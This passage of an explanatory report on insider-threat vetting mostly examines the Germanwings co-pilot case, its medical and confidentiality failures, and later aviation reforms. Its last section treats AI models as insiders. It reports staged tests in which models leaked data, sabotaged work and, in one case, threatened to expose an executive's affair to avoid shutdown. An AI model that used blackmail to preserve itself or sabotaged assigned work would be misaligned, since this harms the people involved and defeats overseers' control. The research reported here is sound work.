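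This advice makes sense because the harm done by a false alarm depends on how the team responds. If a team offers help with debt or grief to 100 troubled employees and only one of them is dangerous, the other 99 lose little and may be grateful. Suspending all 100 would wreck careers, as the FBI's pursuit of Brian Kelley nearly did. But offering help does not suit every case, because a committed spy like Montes would have accepted the counselling and kept spying.

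False alarms also wear down the people who have to check them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut their way into the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They had set off several alarms. Bunn and Sagan explain that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped taking alarms seriously. Analysts who receive too many alerts about their colleagues could easily start ignoring them too.

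Insider-threat programs intrude considerably on employees' privacy even when no one is accused. Analysts may read an employee's payroll, travel, disciplinary and polygraph records together, though only staff who need these records for their work are supposed to see them. Some organisations also scan employees' messages. Shaw describes software that searches them for anger, blame and a sense of victimhood, and flags people who express these much more than their peers.

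Whistleblowers are especially hard for insider-threat programs to handle. Executive Order 13587 forbids the programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, and agencies must involve their lawyers and privacy officials. But an employee preparing a lawful complaint about fraud may be angry, gather documents and contact outsiders, as a leaker would. An analyst may have to investigate to tell the two apart, and by then the employer may know who is complaining.

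Researchers know less about how monitoring affects morale. If resentment helps push people toward betrayal, as Shaw argues, an intrusive program could create some of the risk it is meant to reduce. Bunn and Sagan recommend inexpensive remedies such as fair complaint procedures, recognition for good work and action against bullying managers, but they concede that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to the most serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material. The effect on reporting is clearer. Members of Teixeira's unit kept quiet because they expected security officials to be too harsh, so an agency that punishes people on thin evidence may discourage others from reporting serious concerns.

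## Why did the checks pass the Germanwings co-pilot?

Unlike Jack Teixeira's colleagues, who saw warning signs and played them down, the Germanwings co-pilot's colleagues saw nothing wrong, and he passed every formal check from 2010 onwards. By March 2015 several doctors knew that he was ill, and one suspected psychosis. The illness had apparently begun after his last medical examination, and neither he nor his doctors told the authorities or fully informed the airline.

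On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until he was alone in the cockpit, then crashed the aircraft, killing everyone on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, which amended the report's medical section in June 2025.

### What each check could see

Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, selected the co-pilot for its flying school in early 2008, when he was 20. It accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants that year, about 6 per cent. Working with Germany's aerospace research centre, it assessed their reasoning, interpersonal skills and personality through psychometric tests, simulator exercises and interviews, some with psychologists. Lufthansa could learn from these whether a candidate thought clearly and worked well with others, but it could hardly have learned about his depression,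 because the first known episode began that August, several months after he passed.

Airline pilots also need a medical certificate from an aeromedical examiner, a doctor authorised to certify that they are fit to fly. Pilots of the co-pilot's age renew it every year. He received his first certificate, with no restrictions, in April 2008, but that November he broke off his training because of severe depression with suicidal thoughts. When he applied to renew the certificate in April 2009, he disclosed on the form that he had been in hospital. Lufthansa's aeromedical centre did not renew it, and refused again in mid-July. The check worked this time, partly because he was honest and partly because he could hardly have hidden a long gap in his training.

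Two weeks after the second refusal, the same centre gave him a certificate. His own psychiatrist had written that he was "entirely healthy". A psychiatrist working for the centre recommended him based on that report and phone calls with his psychotherapist, whom he kept seeing until October. BEA points out that he had only just stopped taking antidepressants, so the centre may not have had enough evidence that he was stable.

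German rules at the time allowed Lufthansa's doctors to review their own refusal of the co-pilot's medical certificate. Under the European rules that Germany applied from 2013, they would have had to refer the decision to the national aviation authority, the Luftfahrt-Bundesamt (LBA). BEA regards the lack of a referral as a lost chance for a different decision, but accepts that the LBA might have decided the same way. In 2010, the US Federal Aviation Administration first refused him a private pilot's medical certificate because of his depression, then granted it after reading his doctors' reports.

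His German certificate now carried a waiver, which would become invalid if he had another depression. The waiver did not require him to see a psychiatrist, or to be examined more often than a pilot who had never been ill. Examiners at Lufthansa's centre renewed the certificate seven times between February 2010 and July 2014. All of them knew about his earlier depression, and they assessed his mental state by talking to him and watching how he behaved. The centre's doctors typically ask pilots how they feel, whether they sleep well or have nightmares, what medication they take, and whether they have recently been through something like a divorce or a death in the family.

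A pilot who wants to keep flying can easily guess the best answer to each of these questions. An examiner may still notice dishevelled clothes, confused speech or a very low mood in someone too ill to hide them. But BEA lists no treatment for depression between October 2009 and the winter of 2014, so the co-pilot may have had nothing to hide in those years, and the examiners may have been right each time.

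Flying instructors and examiners could see even less of the co-pilot's state of mind. They rated him above standard, and he passed his last proficiency check in October 2014, about two months before his symptoms began.

His colleagues had the best chance to notice a change. BEA found that none of the pilots and instructors who flew with him in the last months had been worried about his attitude or behaviour in flight. He flew on 35 days between the start of December and the crash, but an airline with about 780 pilots constantly changes its pairings, and two pilots may share a cockpit only a few times. A captain who has never met the co-pilot does not know how he normally behaves. Pilots also work from checklists and standard phrases, which make odd behaviour easier to notice but can also help a troubled pilot hide his troubles. In the American nuclear weapons programs, by contrast, supervisors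 know their staff and must report any change in them.

That left self-report, the duty of the person being checked to disclose facts that could make them lose their job or licence. European rules forbid pilots to fly if they know their health has declined in a way that might make them unsafe. They must then consult an aeromedical examiner, and must also seek advice if they start taking any medication regularly. For up to a year between examinations, this duty was the main protection against a pilot who fell ill and could still do the job. The co-pilot did not contact an examiner after his symptoms began.

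### What his doctors knew

The airline saw a competent pilot with a few days of sick leave, but doctors outside the aviation system saw something very different. The table shows the main consultations the BEA traced. "Not sent" means the sick note never reached Germanwings.

| Date | What the doctors found or did | Sick note |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | He complained of poor sleep and poor vision, and eye specialists found no physical cause | None listed |
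| 17 February 2015 | One doctor diagnosed psychosomatic and anxiety disorders and referred him to a psychiatrist, while another signed him off work | 8 days, not sent |
| 22 February | A doctor signed him off work | 3 days |
| 24 February | A psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant | None listed |
| 9 March | A doctor signed him off work | Length unknown, not sent |
| 10 March | A doctor suspected psychosis and referred him for hospital treatment | None listed |
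| 12 March | The same doctor signed him off work | 19 days, not sent |
| 16 March | The psychiatrist prescribed more medication | None listed |
| 18 March | A doctor signed him off work | 5 days |

The 19-day sick note covered the day of the crash, so the co-pilot should not have been on the roster if Germanwings had received it. Instead, the roster showed him as sick from 16 to 22 March and available again on 23 March, as it would for anyone returning from a week's illness.

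None of the doctors told the airline or the LBA, and German law gave them good reason to keep quiet, since a doctor who unlawfully reveals a patient's secret can go to prison for up to a year. The criminal code has a general defence for people who break a rule to avert an imminent danger, if they have no other way to avert it and the interest they protect clearly outweighs the one they harm. BEA thinks a doctor could in theory have relied on this defence, but nobody had defined what counts as an imminent danger when a pilot is sick.

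BEA also surveyed doctors about confidentiality and found that they tend to report a patient only when the threat is obvious, because they want to preserve patients' trust and fear lawsuits or losing the right to practise. The co-pilot's doctors had also signed him off work, so they probably assumed that he would stay at home and passengers would be safe. Their actual thinking is unknown because they, like his relatives, used their right to refuse interviews.

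Some countries already required doctors to report pilots whose health could endanger flights. In Canada, a doctor who believes that a pilot's condition is likely to endanger aviation must inform a government medical adviser immediately. Pilots have to tell the doctor what they do for a living, and nobody can sue a doctor who reports in good faith. Israel and Norway also have reporting rules specifically for pilots. BEA recommended clear duties of this kind across Europe, with legal protection for doctors. In the *FSF Statement on Germanwings Accident Report* (2016), Jon Beatty of the Flight Safety Foundation commended the investigators for pressing regulators to find a better balance between privacy and public safety.

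The argument against compulsory reporting is that patients who fear it may avoid doctors or lie to them. The co-pilot saw at least five private doctors as well as eye specialists and a psychiatrist. If he had known that any of them might report him, he might have seen none of them and gone untreated. Confidentiality also protects passengers in the many cases where a pilot gets help early, takes time off and recovers. Still, the balance looks wrong in this case, because a doctor who thinks an airline pilot may be psychotic should not have to risk prison to find out whether the pilot is still flying.

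### Why he did not report himself

BEA gives three likely reasons for the co-pilot's silence: his illness, the money he stood to lose, and what flying meant to him.

The illness may have damaged his ability to recognise that he should stop flying. Self-report has this basic weakness in psychiatric cases, because the person assessing the risk is the one whose thinking has changed. But impaired judgement does not fully explain this case. He knew he was unwell, since he kept seeking treatment and emailed his psychiatrist about extra medication he had taken. He also handed in some sick notes and withheld others, which suggests he could still work out what his employer would learn from them.

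Being found permanently unfit to fly would have caused the co-pilot a heavy financial loss. Trainees paid €60,000 of the €150,000 cost of Lufthansa's course, and he had borrowed about €41,000. The company's insurance would have given him a one-time payment of €58,799, roughly what he had paid for his training, but nothing to replace his salary. Most Lufthansa pilots buy extra insurance. He had none, and in December 2014 he wrote in an email that the waiver on his medical certificate was making it hard to get. Lufthansa had that waiver on file because it knew about his first depression, so his earlier disclosure had increased the amount of money he stood to lose by disclosing again.

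He would also have lost the career he had worked towards since he was 20. BEA notes that pilots tend to be passionate about flying and value the job's status, and may overestimate their ability to compensate for an illness. A relapse would automatically have invalidated his waiver, so he could not have told an examiner and hoped for leniency on the spot.

BEA's formal conclusions give a slightly different list of factors. They keep the co-pilot's fear of losing his licence and the lack of insurance, omit his impaired judgement, and add the lack of clear guidance for doctors. This second list is more useful to regulators because they can change insurance and guidance but not a sick pilot's judgement.

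Many other pilots have also kept psychological conditions or medication from their examiners. BEA cites a 2003 study of 61 pilots who died in American civil aviation accidents and had traces of common antidepressants in their bodies. Only seven had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the regulator, and only three of those had reported the drug. Illness or medication did not necessarily cause the crashes.

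People disclose more when they have less to lose. At the French electricity company EDF, nuclear plant workers whom doctors find unfit move to another job on the same salary. EDF's doctors told BEA that they were confident of hearing about illness, partly for this reason, but that is their impression rather than a measurement. Security vetting can also make people fear losing their jobs if they disclose a problem, as it did with Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer in debt.

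Germanwings pilots could also get confidential support from the Mayday Foundation, which is run with the help of other pilots and assists 300 to 400 pilots at German airlines each year. BEA found no record that the co-pilot had used it.

### The 1 per cent rule

No examiner can guarantee that a pilot will stay well, so regulators must decide how much risk to accept. Some European countries use the "1% rule", which is based on a manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. Under this rule, a pilot can fly if the chance that a medical condition will incapacitate them in the next year is at most 1 per cent. The table shows how the rule follows from a target for fatal accidents.

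| Step | Acceptable rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Start with an acceptable rate of fatal accidents | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Allow a tenth of these to come from the failure of one system, such as the pilot | 10⁻⁸ |
| Allow a tenth of those to come from medical incapacity | 10⁻⁹ |
| Multiply by 10, because the critical phases take up at most a tenth of a flight | 10⁻⁸ |
| Multiply by 100, because a second pilot fails to take over at most once in 100 cases | 10⁻⁶ |

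A year has 8,760 hours, which the manual rounds to 10,000. A condition that strikes once in a million hours therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of striking in a given year.

This result assumes that a second pilot can take over. Without one, the acceptable risk would be 100 times lower. The assumption is reasonable for a heart attack or a seizure, and in simulator studies the second pilot failed to take over in only 0.25 per cent of cases. But it requires the second pilot to be in the cockpit and the first pilot not to resist, and neither is safe to assume if the first pilot acts deliberately.

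BEA therefore removes the factor of 100 for mental disorders that could lead a pilot to endanger the aircraft on purpose. This lowers the acceptable rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, which multiplied by 10,000 hours is 0.01 per cent a year. At that limit, one pilot in 10,000 with the same condition would make such an attempt each year, instead of one in 100. BEA writes that the target should be lower by "at least two orders of magnitude". A third could be justified, because the multiplication by 10 for critical phases makes little sense for a deliberate act, which can be fatal at any stage of a flight. Without it, the limit would be 0.001 per cent a year.

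A second pilot still gives some protection, though far less than the 99 per cent in the calculation. BEA searched its own records and the international database and found 12 events since 1980, excluding terrorism, in which a crew member had deliberately caused a crash, might have done so, or had endangered a flight through mental disturbance. In Morocco in 1994 and Japan in 1982, another pilot was present but could not prevent the crash. In 2012, however, a JetBlue captain became incoherent on a flight from New York, and his first officer landed safely with help from an off-duty captain and several passengers.

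The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure a risk this small. Doctors have good data on how often people with certain heart conditions collapse, but little on how often a particular psychiatric history leads to a deliberate crash. About 10 per cent of people say they have had a period of depression. If the same is true of Britain's roughly 20,000 pilots with airline-grade medical certificates, about 2,000 of them have such a history. Even if their risk were exactly 0.01 per cent a year, researchers would have to follow all 2,000 for five years to expect a single case. BEA concedes that the target may be difficult to reach, and that closer psychiatric checks on pilots with a known history might only bring the risk to around the old 1 per cent level. The 0.01 per cent target is a good reason to take mental illness more seriously, but an examiner cannot apply it to an individual pilot.

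### Could anyone have known?

There is a strong case that his intent was undetectable. The psychiatrists and aviation doctors BEA consulted generally agreed that the sudden onset of psychosis is impossible to predict. Some disorders come and go, so an examination during a calm period may find no trace of them, and a patient determined to appear healthy can defeat most tests. Prosecutors found evidence that the co-pilot had planned the act and concealed his illness from his employer, according to Gulf Times' *Doctor urged psychiatric hospital for Germanwings pilot before crash*. Most of the specialists also opposed extensive psychiatric testing of every pilot. Because so few pilots are dangerous, it would ground many healthy ones during pointless investigations, the same problem that makes polygraph screening so wasteful.

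On this view, better examinations would have changed nothing. BEA concludes that neither the authorities nor his employer could have stopped him from flying that day, because nobody had informed them.

The co-pilot's last aeromedical examination was in July 2014, and his symptoms apparently began in December, so an examiner who found him well in July was probably right. By the following March, several doctors' practices held evidence of his illness, and two weeks before the crash a doctor had recommended hospital treatment. The system failed to connect the doctors who knew about the illness with the officials who could ground him, which is what its critics complain about.

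If the waiver had required an examination every six months, one would have fallen in late January 2015, when the co-pilot was already seeing doctors about his sleep and vision. He might have lied, and the symptoms might have seemed minor, but a psychiatrist who knew his history would at least have had a chance to question him. The BEA recommended defined follow-up for pilots with a psychiatric history, and the reforms after the crash took up several of its proposals.

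Germany's aviation authority, the LBA, was also poorly placed to supervise the process. In July 2014, inspectors from the European Aviation Safety Agency concluded that it lacked the powers to fulfil its medical responsibilities. Privacy rules kept pilots' medical reports from it, and an amendment that December gave it access only to reports without names. Its licensing department received the names, but the LBA could not match them to the reports. Nor could it tell BEA how many airline pilots it certified or refused each year.

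Relatives of the victims took this complaint to court, arguing when their case opened in August 2026 that the LBA had neglected its duties (n-tv, *Enttäuschung zum Prozessauftakt um Germanwings-Katastrophe*, 2026). In October the regional court in Braunschweig dismissed the damages claim, which 30 relatives had brought against the German state (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *Germanwings-Absturz in Frankreich*, 2026). The court ruled on whether the state owes them compensation, which is a narrower question than whether a better system would have caught the illness.

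Both readings are right. There is no good evidence that anyone could have detected his plan, and even the doctor who suspected psychosis may have had no idea that he might harm others. But an aeromedical examiner can ground a pilot simply for being unfit to fly, without knowing of any plan, and by 10 March his unfitness was not in doubt. A doctor had already established that he was too ill to work, which is far easier than predicting a rare and terrible act.

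Grounding the co-pilot would not have removed every danger. In 1999 an Air Botswana pilot whose licence was no longer valid for medical reasons still took an aircraft and deliberately crashed it, killing only himself. EDF deals with this risk by disabling an employee's electronic access card as soon as the medical certificate expires.

### An ill man, not a disloyal one

The co-pilot was probably ill rather than disloyal. Most of BEA's expert advisers thought the evidence was consistent with a psychotic depressive episode lasting from December 2014 until the crash. They could not make a firm diagnosis from the limited records and did not rule out other conditions, including a personality disorder. Nothing in BEA's account suggests that he was serving another country or cause.

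The co-pilot's case has limited value as a lesson about hidden loyalty, in people or in AI systems, because his intention may have existed for only a few weeks and treatment might have ended it. Ana Montes, by contrast, had a settled aim that no medical treatment would have changed. The co-pilot's case is better evidence about checks that depend on honest answers and about how quickly a correct result can go out of date.

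The Germanwings case is also poor evidence about people with depression, who seldom become violent. Depression is common, while BEA found only 12 dangerous events of any psychiatric kind in 35 years of world aviation, and several of those had nothing to do with depression. Since 1987 Australia has allowed some pilots to fly while taking antidepressants. Researchers there compared 481 people with aviation medical certificates who were prescribed these drugs between 1993 and 2004 with a matched group who were not. Those prescribed the drugs had 18 accidents and 113 less serious incidents, while the matched group had 15 and 131. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Australian authorities knew about these prescriptions and could monitor the pilots, whereas the Germanwings co-pilot was flying while ill and no aviation doctor knew.

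## How did aviation change its pilot checks after Germanwings?

The Germanwings co-pilot kept flying partly because the system relied on him to report his own illness. After the crash, regulators could search harder for dangerous pilots through more psychological tests and stricter medical examinations, or make it safer for ill pilots to speak up by protecting their careers, income and privacy. These approaches can conflict, because a pilot who expects a harsher examination has more reason to hide something. Europe tried some of both. The United States rejected routine psychological testing and gradually relaxed its rules on treatment.

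### A second person in the cockpit

The quickest change came three days after the crash, when the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended in *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In practice, a flight attendant would come in whenever a pilot went to the toilet. This precaution did not depend on knowing which pilots were ill.

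The reason was the cockpit door, which airlines had reinforced after the September 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out. According to BEA, the co-pilot started the descent less than half a minute after the door closed behind the captain. He kept the door locked for about ten minutes while people knocked on it and finally struck it violently. A flight attendant in the cockpit might have been able to open it.

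The rule is weaker than the one for nuclear weapons because a flight attendant may not notice that a pilot has selected a dangerous altitude and may be unable to stop a pilot who resists.

EASA asked for opinions on the rule in early 2016 and received almost 3,800 answers, 86 per cent of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the result, it counted every answer from airlines, national authorities and trade associations but only a sample from individuals, which gave 268 answers. Of these, 165 rated the measure as not effective and appropriate, and 81 took the opposite view, according to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016). Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned security, and some also mentioned distraction and extra work for cabin crew.

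The survey is weak evidence about whether the rule works because it collected opinions, many from people whose work the rule disrupted. EASA warned that the answers might not be representative, but it still relaxed its advice in July 2016, leaving each airline to assess the risk and decide for itself. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule the following year.

Ten years later, in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on 18 May, EASA went back to recommending two people in the cockpit at all times. It cited four serious events in which a pilot had been alone, including a 2024 Lufthansa flight on which the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. It also cited experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory, and at European airlines that had kept it voluntarily. In EASA's view, the rule had not created risks there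 that outweighed the danger of a pilot being locked out.

The new version of the recommendation is more detailed than the original. The second person in the cockpit can be a flight attendant with more than a year's experience at the airline, but not the senior one, who must manage the cabin. Their duties include operating the door, and they need training in how to respond when a pilot is obviously incapacitated. They may not sit in a pilot's seat unless they are qualified to. The recommendation does not apply to aircraft without a spare cockpit seat, or to flights with fewer than two cabin crew.

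EASA says the rule is now mainly meant to protect against a pilot collapsing. That is a better argument for the rule than the one from 2015, because a collapsed pilot does not resist and a flight attendant can let the other pilot back in. The rule probably also offers some deterrence against a deliberate act and a chance to open the door during one, but such acts are too rare for anyone to measure the benefit. It remains a recommendation, and national authorities can accept an airline's refusal if the airline shows that its own measures are equally safe.

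### How much do pilots conceal?

Every other reform depends on how often and why pilots hide illness. Airlines and regulators cannot learn this from their medical records, which contain only what pilots chose to disclose, so researchers have used anonymous surveys.

*Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey that ran from April to December 2015, starting just after the crash. The survey recruited airline pilots through unions, airlines and airports, and did not record internet addresses. Of the 1,848 pilots who answered its standard nine-question screening test for depression, 233 (12.6 per cent) scored above the usual threshold. Only 57 pilots in the survey reported ever being diagnosed with depression. Seventy-five had thought in the previous two weeks that they would be better off dead, or had thought of hurting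 themselves, and 49 of those had flown for an airline in the past month.

The gap between 233 and 57 is not a reliable count of hidden illness, because the screening test is too inaccurate. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which it correctly cleared 88 per cent of people without depression. If it were equally accurate among pilots, it would wrongly flag 12 per cent of healthy ones, almost as many as the 12.6 per cent it flagged in the survey. On those figures, fewer than 1 per cent of the pilots would have been depressed. The test may well make fewer mistakes among healthy working people than among patients, so the true share is probably higher, but the survey data aren't enough to tell how much higher.

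The answers about suicidal thoughts are harder to dismiss, though a pilot could have been reporting a passing thought. The sample was also not random, and only about half of the pilots who began the survey finished it. Depressed pilots may have been keener than others to answer, or less able to face the questions.

*Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a 2018 review, found estimates of depression among airline pilots ranging from 1.9 to 12.6 per cent. Anonymous studies produced higher figures than studies that identified the pilots, and the review suggested that pilots may conceal depression because they fear for their careers. In a 2017 letter about the survey by Wu and colleagues, the Aerospace Medical Association, a professional body for aviation doctors, described the literature as insufficient and called for more research (Scarpa, Sventek and colleagues, 2017, *Aerospace medical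 association letter to the editor*).

In a study published in 2022, the neurologist William Hoffman and colleagues asked American pilots directly about concealment. They recruited pilots through social media and Air Force clinics, and analysed answers from 3,765 of them. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), by the pilots' union ALPA, reports that 56.1 per cent had avoided health care in some way, mostly for fear of losing their medical certificate, and 26.8 per cent had misrepresented or withheld information. Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study* reports that 7 per cent had not disclosed a prescription medicine. Younger pilots and women were more likely to withhold information.

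These figures cover any health problem, not just mental illness, and any kind of pilot, including private and military ones. "Avoiding health care" also includes mild behaviour such as asking a doctor friend for advice. The 26.8 per cent figure is therefore more useful, but even that does not mean a quarter of pilots are hiding something dangerous. Among US military pilots, 42.5 per cent had withheld information during medical screening, according to *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*.

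*Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety*, a 2018 study, linked 5 per cent of fatal accidents in American general aviation (mostly private flying) in 2015 to health problems that the pilots had not reported. The researchers thought this was probably an underestimate.

### What European airlines must now do

The European Commission adopted its main legal response, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042*, in July 2018. Airlines had to comply from February 2021, six months later than planned because of the pandemic. The table compares each requirement with what happened in the Germanwings case.

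| Requirement | What it involves | Germanwings co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological assessment | Airlines must assess pilots before they begin regular flights, though smaller or simpler operators may use an internal assessment | He passed similar tests in 2008, months before his first known depression |
| Alcohol and drug testing | Inspectors test crews for alcohol at airports, and airlines must have a policy to prevent and detect misuse of other substances | He was ill, and antidepressants are not on the regulation's list of substances |
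| Support programme | Airlines must give every pilot access to confidential, "non-punitive" help with any problem that could affect their flying | He could already have contacted the Mayday Foundation, but BEA found no record that he did |

None of these requirements would clearly have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot. Like an entry check for spies, the psychological assessment comes too early to catch people who change later. It may still help determine whether a pilot suits the working environment, which is the purpose the regulation describes. Alcohol testing is the easiest to defend on accuracy, because a breath test measures what makes a pilot unsafe and does not depend on an honest answer.

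Britain, which had left the EU, did not make the psychological assessment compulsory. Its regulator planned guidance for airlines that chose to use one, according to Aviation Week's *Europe's Flight Crew Mental Health Rules Take Effect*.

### Does peer support make pilots more open?

Of the regulation's measures, peer support deals most directly with the co-pilot's silence. A pilot who is drinking too much or going through a divorce can talk to a trained colleague before the problem ends their career. The colleague can suggest treatment, explain how to get a medical certificate back, and put the pilot in touch with a psychologist. According to *Mental Health Research and Peer Support*, a set of slides by the EASA doctor Panait, the airline should see only anonymised data. The regulation treats confidentiality as necessary for the programme to work.

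But a peer may learn that a colleague is unfit and still flying, as the co-pilot's doctors might have. Panait lists two risks, that confidentiality is breached and that a programme becomes an "umbrella" for unfit pilots. A research report for EASA suggests closer links between peer groups and aeromedical examiners, because self-report is weak in mental illness. Closer links would help to ground someone like the co-pilot, but they might also deter pilots from contacting a peer at all.

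There is still no good evidence on whether peer support increases disclosure. The regulation required EASA to review whether the rules were effective, but the agency decided it was too early to judge. Most airlines that responded to its evaluation had their programmes running. However, *Peer Support Evaluation* (Franklin, 2024) reports that only about 14 per cent of aeroplane operators and 5 per cent of helicopter operators responded, and that there was little data on how many pilots used the programmes. Flight and cabin crew largely supported the rules, but some doubted that their personal data would stay private.

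Some pilots still feared the examiner after the rules changed. Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, anonymously surveyed 1,220 members of a French pilots' union in September and October 2022, more than a year after the rules took effect. In the survey, 28.3 per cent said they would not tell their examiner about a mental health problem, while 54.0 per cent said they would report one if their career were protected. There is no comparable survey from before the rules, so concealment could have fallen and still be common. The survey also recorded what pilots said they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they actually do.

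The answers suggest that money and job security matter at least as much as having someone to talk to. In a November 2025 presentation to helicopter operators, EASA (2025) recommended temporary relief from flying duties and limits on the financial cost of losing a licence. These measures would address the co-pilot's situation more directly than a telephone line, since he had no insurance against losing his income. But insecure contracts and worries about career prospects may discourage crew from reporting fatigue, according to a 2026 EASA study covered in Aviation Today's *EASA report exposes safety reporting divide and rising aircrew fatigue concerns*.

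Pilots may also misjudge themselves. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a 2025 review, reports that they tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. If so, a programme that relies on pilots to call for themselves will miss some who need it, so worried colleagues should be able to call too.

### The American approach

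American regulators considered routine psychological testing after the crash and decided against it. The Aerospace Medical Association opposed it, as did most of the specialists BEA consulted. The association had advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that in-depth testing for serious mental illness was not a productive use of routine medical examinations. According to the 2018 study *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident*, the association's working group wanted examiners to pay more attention to common, less serious problems. In 2016 the FAA agreed that there was no convincing evidence that routine testing would improve safety.

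Routine testing would also produce many false positives. If all of the world's roughly 140,000 airline pilots took the depression test that Wu and colleagues used, it could flag almost 17,000 of them even if none were depressed. Some pilots would not answer honestly, since their jobs would depend on the score.

The FAA has instead made it easier for pilots to fly while being treated. Until 2010 it refused medical certificates to pilots taking antidepressants. That year it began to allow four common ones, fluoxetine, sertraline, citalopram and escitalopram, for pilots whose condition was stable. These pilots need a "special issuance", a certificate for people whose condition would otherwise disqualify them. The FAA has since accepted more drugs, including bupropion, and cut the waiting period from 12 months to six or less.

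Still, pilots kept hiding illness. In late 2023 prosecutors charged an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot with trying to disable a jet's engines in flight, and he told police he was having a nervous breakdown, according to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026). Within weeks the FAA announced an advisory committee on mental health, which made 24 recommendations in April 2024, including a way for pilots to disclose conditions without being punished and wider use of peer support.

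In August 2026 the FAA let aeromedical examiners renew special issuances themselves for eligible pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals*). In October it launched an online tool that lists acceptable medications and how long pilots must wait before flying (Ryan, 2026, *New FAA Tool Helps Pilots Check Medication Restrictions*). That month it also outlined plans to reduce its backlog of medical reviews (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*). Pilots cannot fly while they wait for the FAA's decision, so longer delays give them more reason to hide a condition.

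Congress has moved in the same direction. On 24 September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act, named after a student pilot who killed himself in 2021. The bill gives the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules, and two years to adopt the 2024 committee's recommendations or explain to Congress why it has not. It authorises up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028, partly to recruit and train examiners, including psychiatrists, and to reduce the backlog. The House had passed its own version in September 2025, so it had to act again before the bill could go to the president (Ryan 2026, *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*). The Senate also passed a separate bill requiring the FAA to publish clear guidance on medications.

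If the FAA certifies more pilots with a psychiatric history, some of them may relapse in the air. But many such pilots already fly without telling anyone, and an examiner can monitor only those who come forward. Nobody knows yet whether the changes lead enough of them to do so. The FAA could find out fairly cheaply by commissioning an anonymous survey like Hoffman's now and repeating it every few years.

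### Later crashes under investigation

Two later crashes have led to public speculation about the pilots, but the official findings below do not establish that anyone acted deliberately. China Eastern flight 5735 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people. In a March 2024 update, China's civil aviation regulator reported no faults in the aircraft before take-off and gave no cause for the crash. Air India flight 171 crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people. In a July 2025 preliminary report, India's accident investigators found that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off, but did not say how or why.

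## Which parts of human vetting apply to AI systems?

American agencies now let AI models handle material that a person would need a clearance to see. The US military runs models on classified networks, and its AI service GenAI.mil has reached more than 1.3 million users, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). The memo, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that agencies should treat such models as insiders. Martin and Mercer had already argued in October 2025 for applying ideas from personnel security to AI. Graves chairs the intelligence and security studies department at The Citadel, a military college. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026), he argues that agencies should extend counterintelligence to their AI models.

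There is a good case that a model can be in the same position as a trusted employee, but a weaker one for vetting it in the same way. Some human vetting methods fail on models, while others work better on models than on people.

### The argument for the comparison

The argument has four premises: organisations give models trusted access, they leave models some discretion, nobody can read a model's goals from outside, and a model could do serious harm.

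The evidence is strongest for trusted access. American military staff use models on classified networks. They can also build AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and run them on the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Private companies are in a similar position. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 600 chief information security officers in which insider risk from AI agents appeared at 95 per cent of companies. Trellix, which ran the survey, sells security products, so the figure deserves some caution.

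An insider has discretion as well as access. A filing cabinet holds secrets, but it isn't an insider because it makes no choices. A model that summarises intelligence reports chooses what to leave out, and the analyst who reads the summary may never learn what is missing. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers helping to draft its key judgements. Graves compares this position with that of Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who rose to head the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence. Philby could steal documents, and he also helped decide what his service believed about Moscow.

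Nobody can tell a model's goals from its answers alone, just as nobody could tell Ana Montes's loyalties from her reports. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Martin and Mercer warn that this text comes from the same statistical prediction as the answer, so it may not show how the model reached its conclusion. Still, goals are less hidden in models than in people, because researchers can partly interpret a model's internal activity.

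In staged tests, models have leaked information, blackmailed people and sabotaged work. In one test that Graves describes, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude read a fictional firm's email, and Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to shut it down. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in a contrived test does not show what a model will do in real use, but add that occasional anomalies have already occurred there.

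If all four premises hold, an organisation must decide how far to trust an AI system whose aims it cannot observe. Vetting exists to solve this problem with people, but its methods may not work on AI systems.

### Does it matter whether a model means harm?

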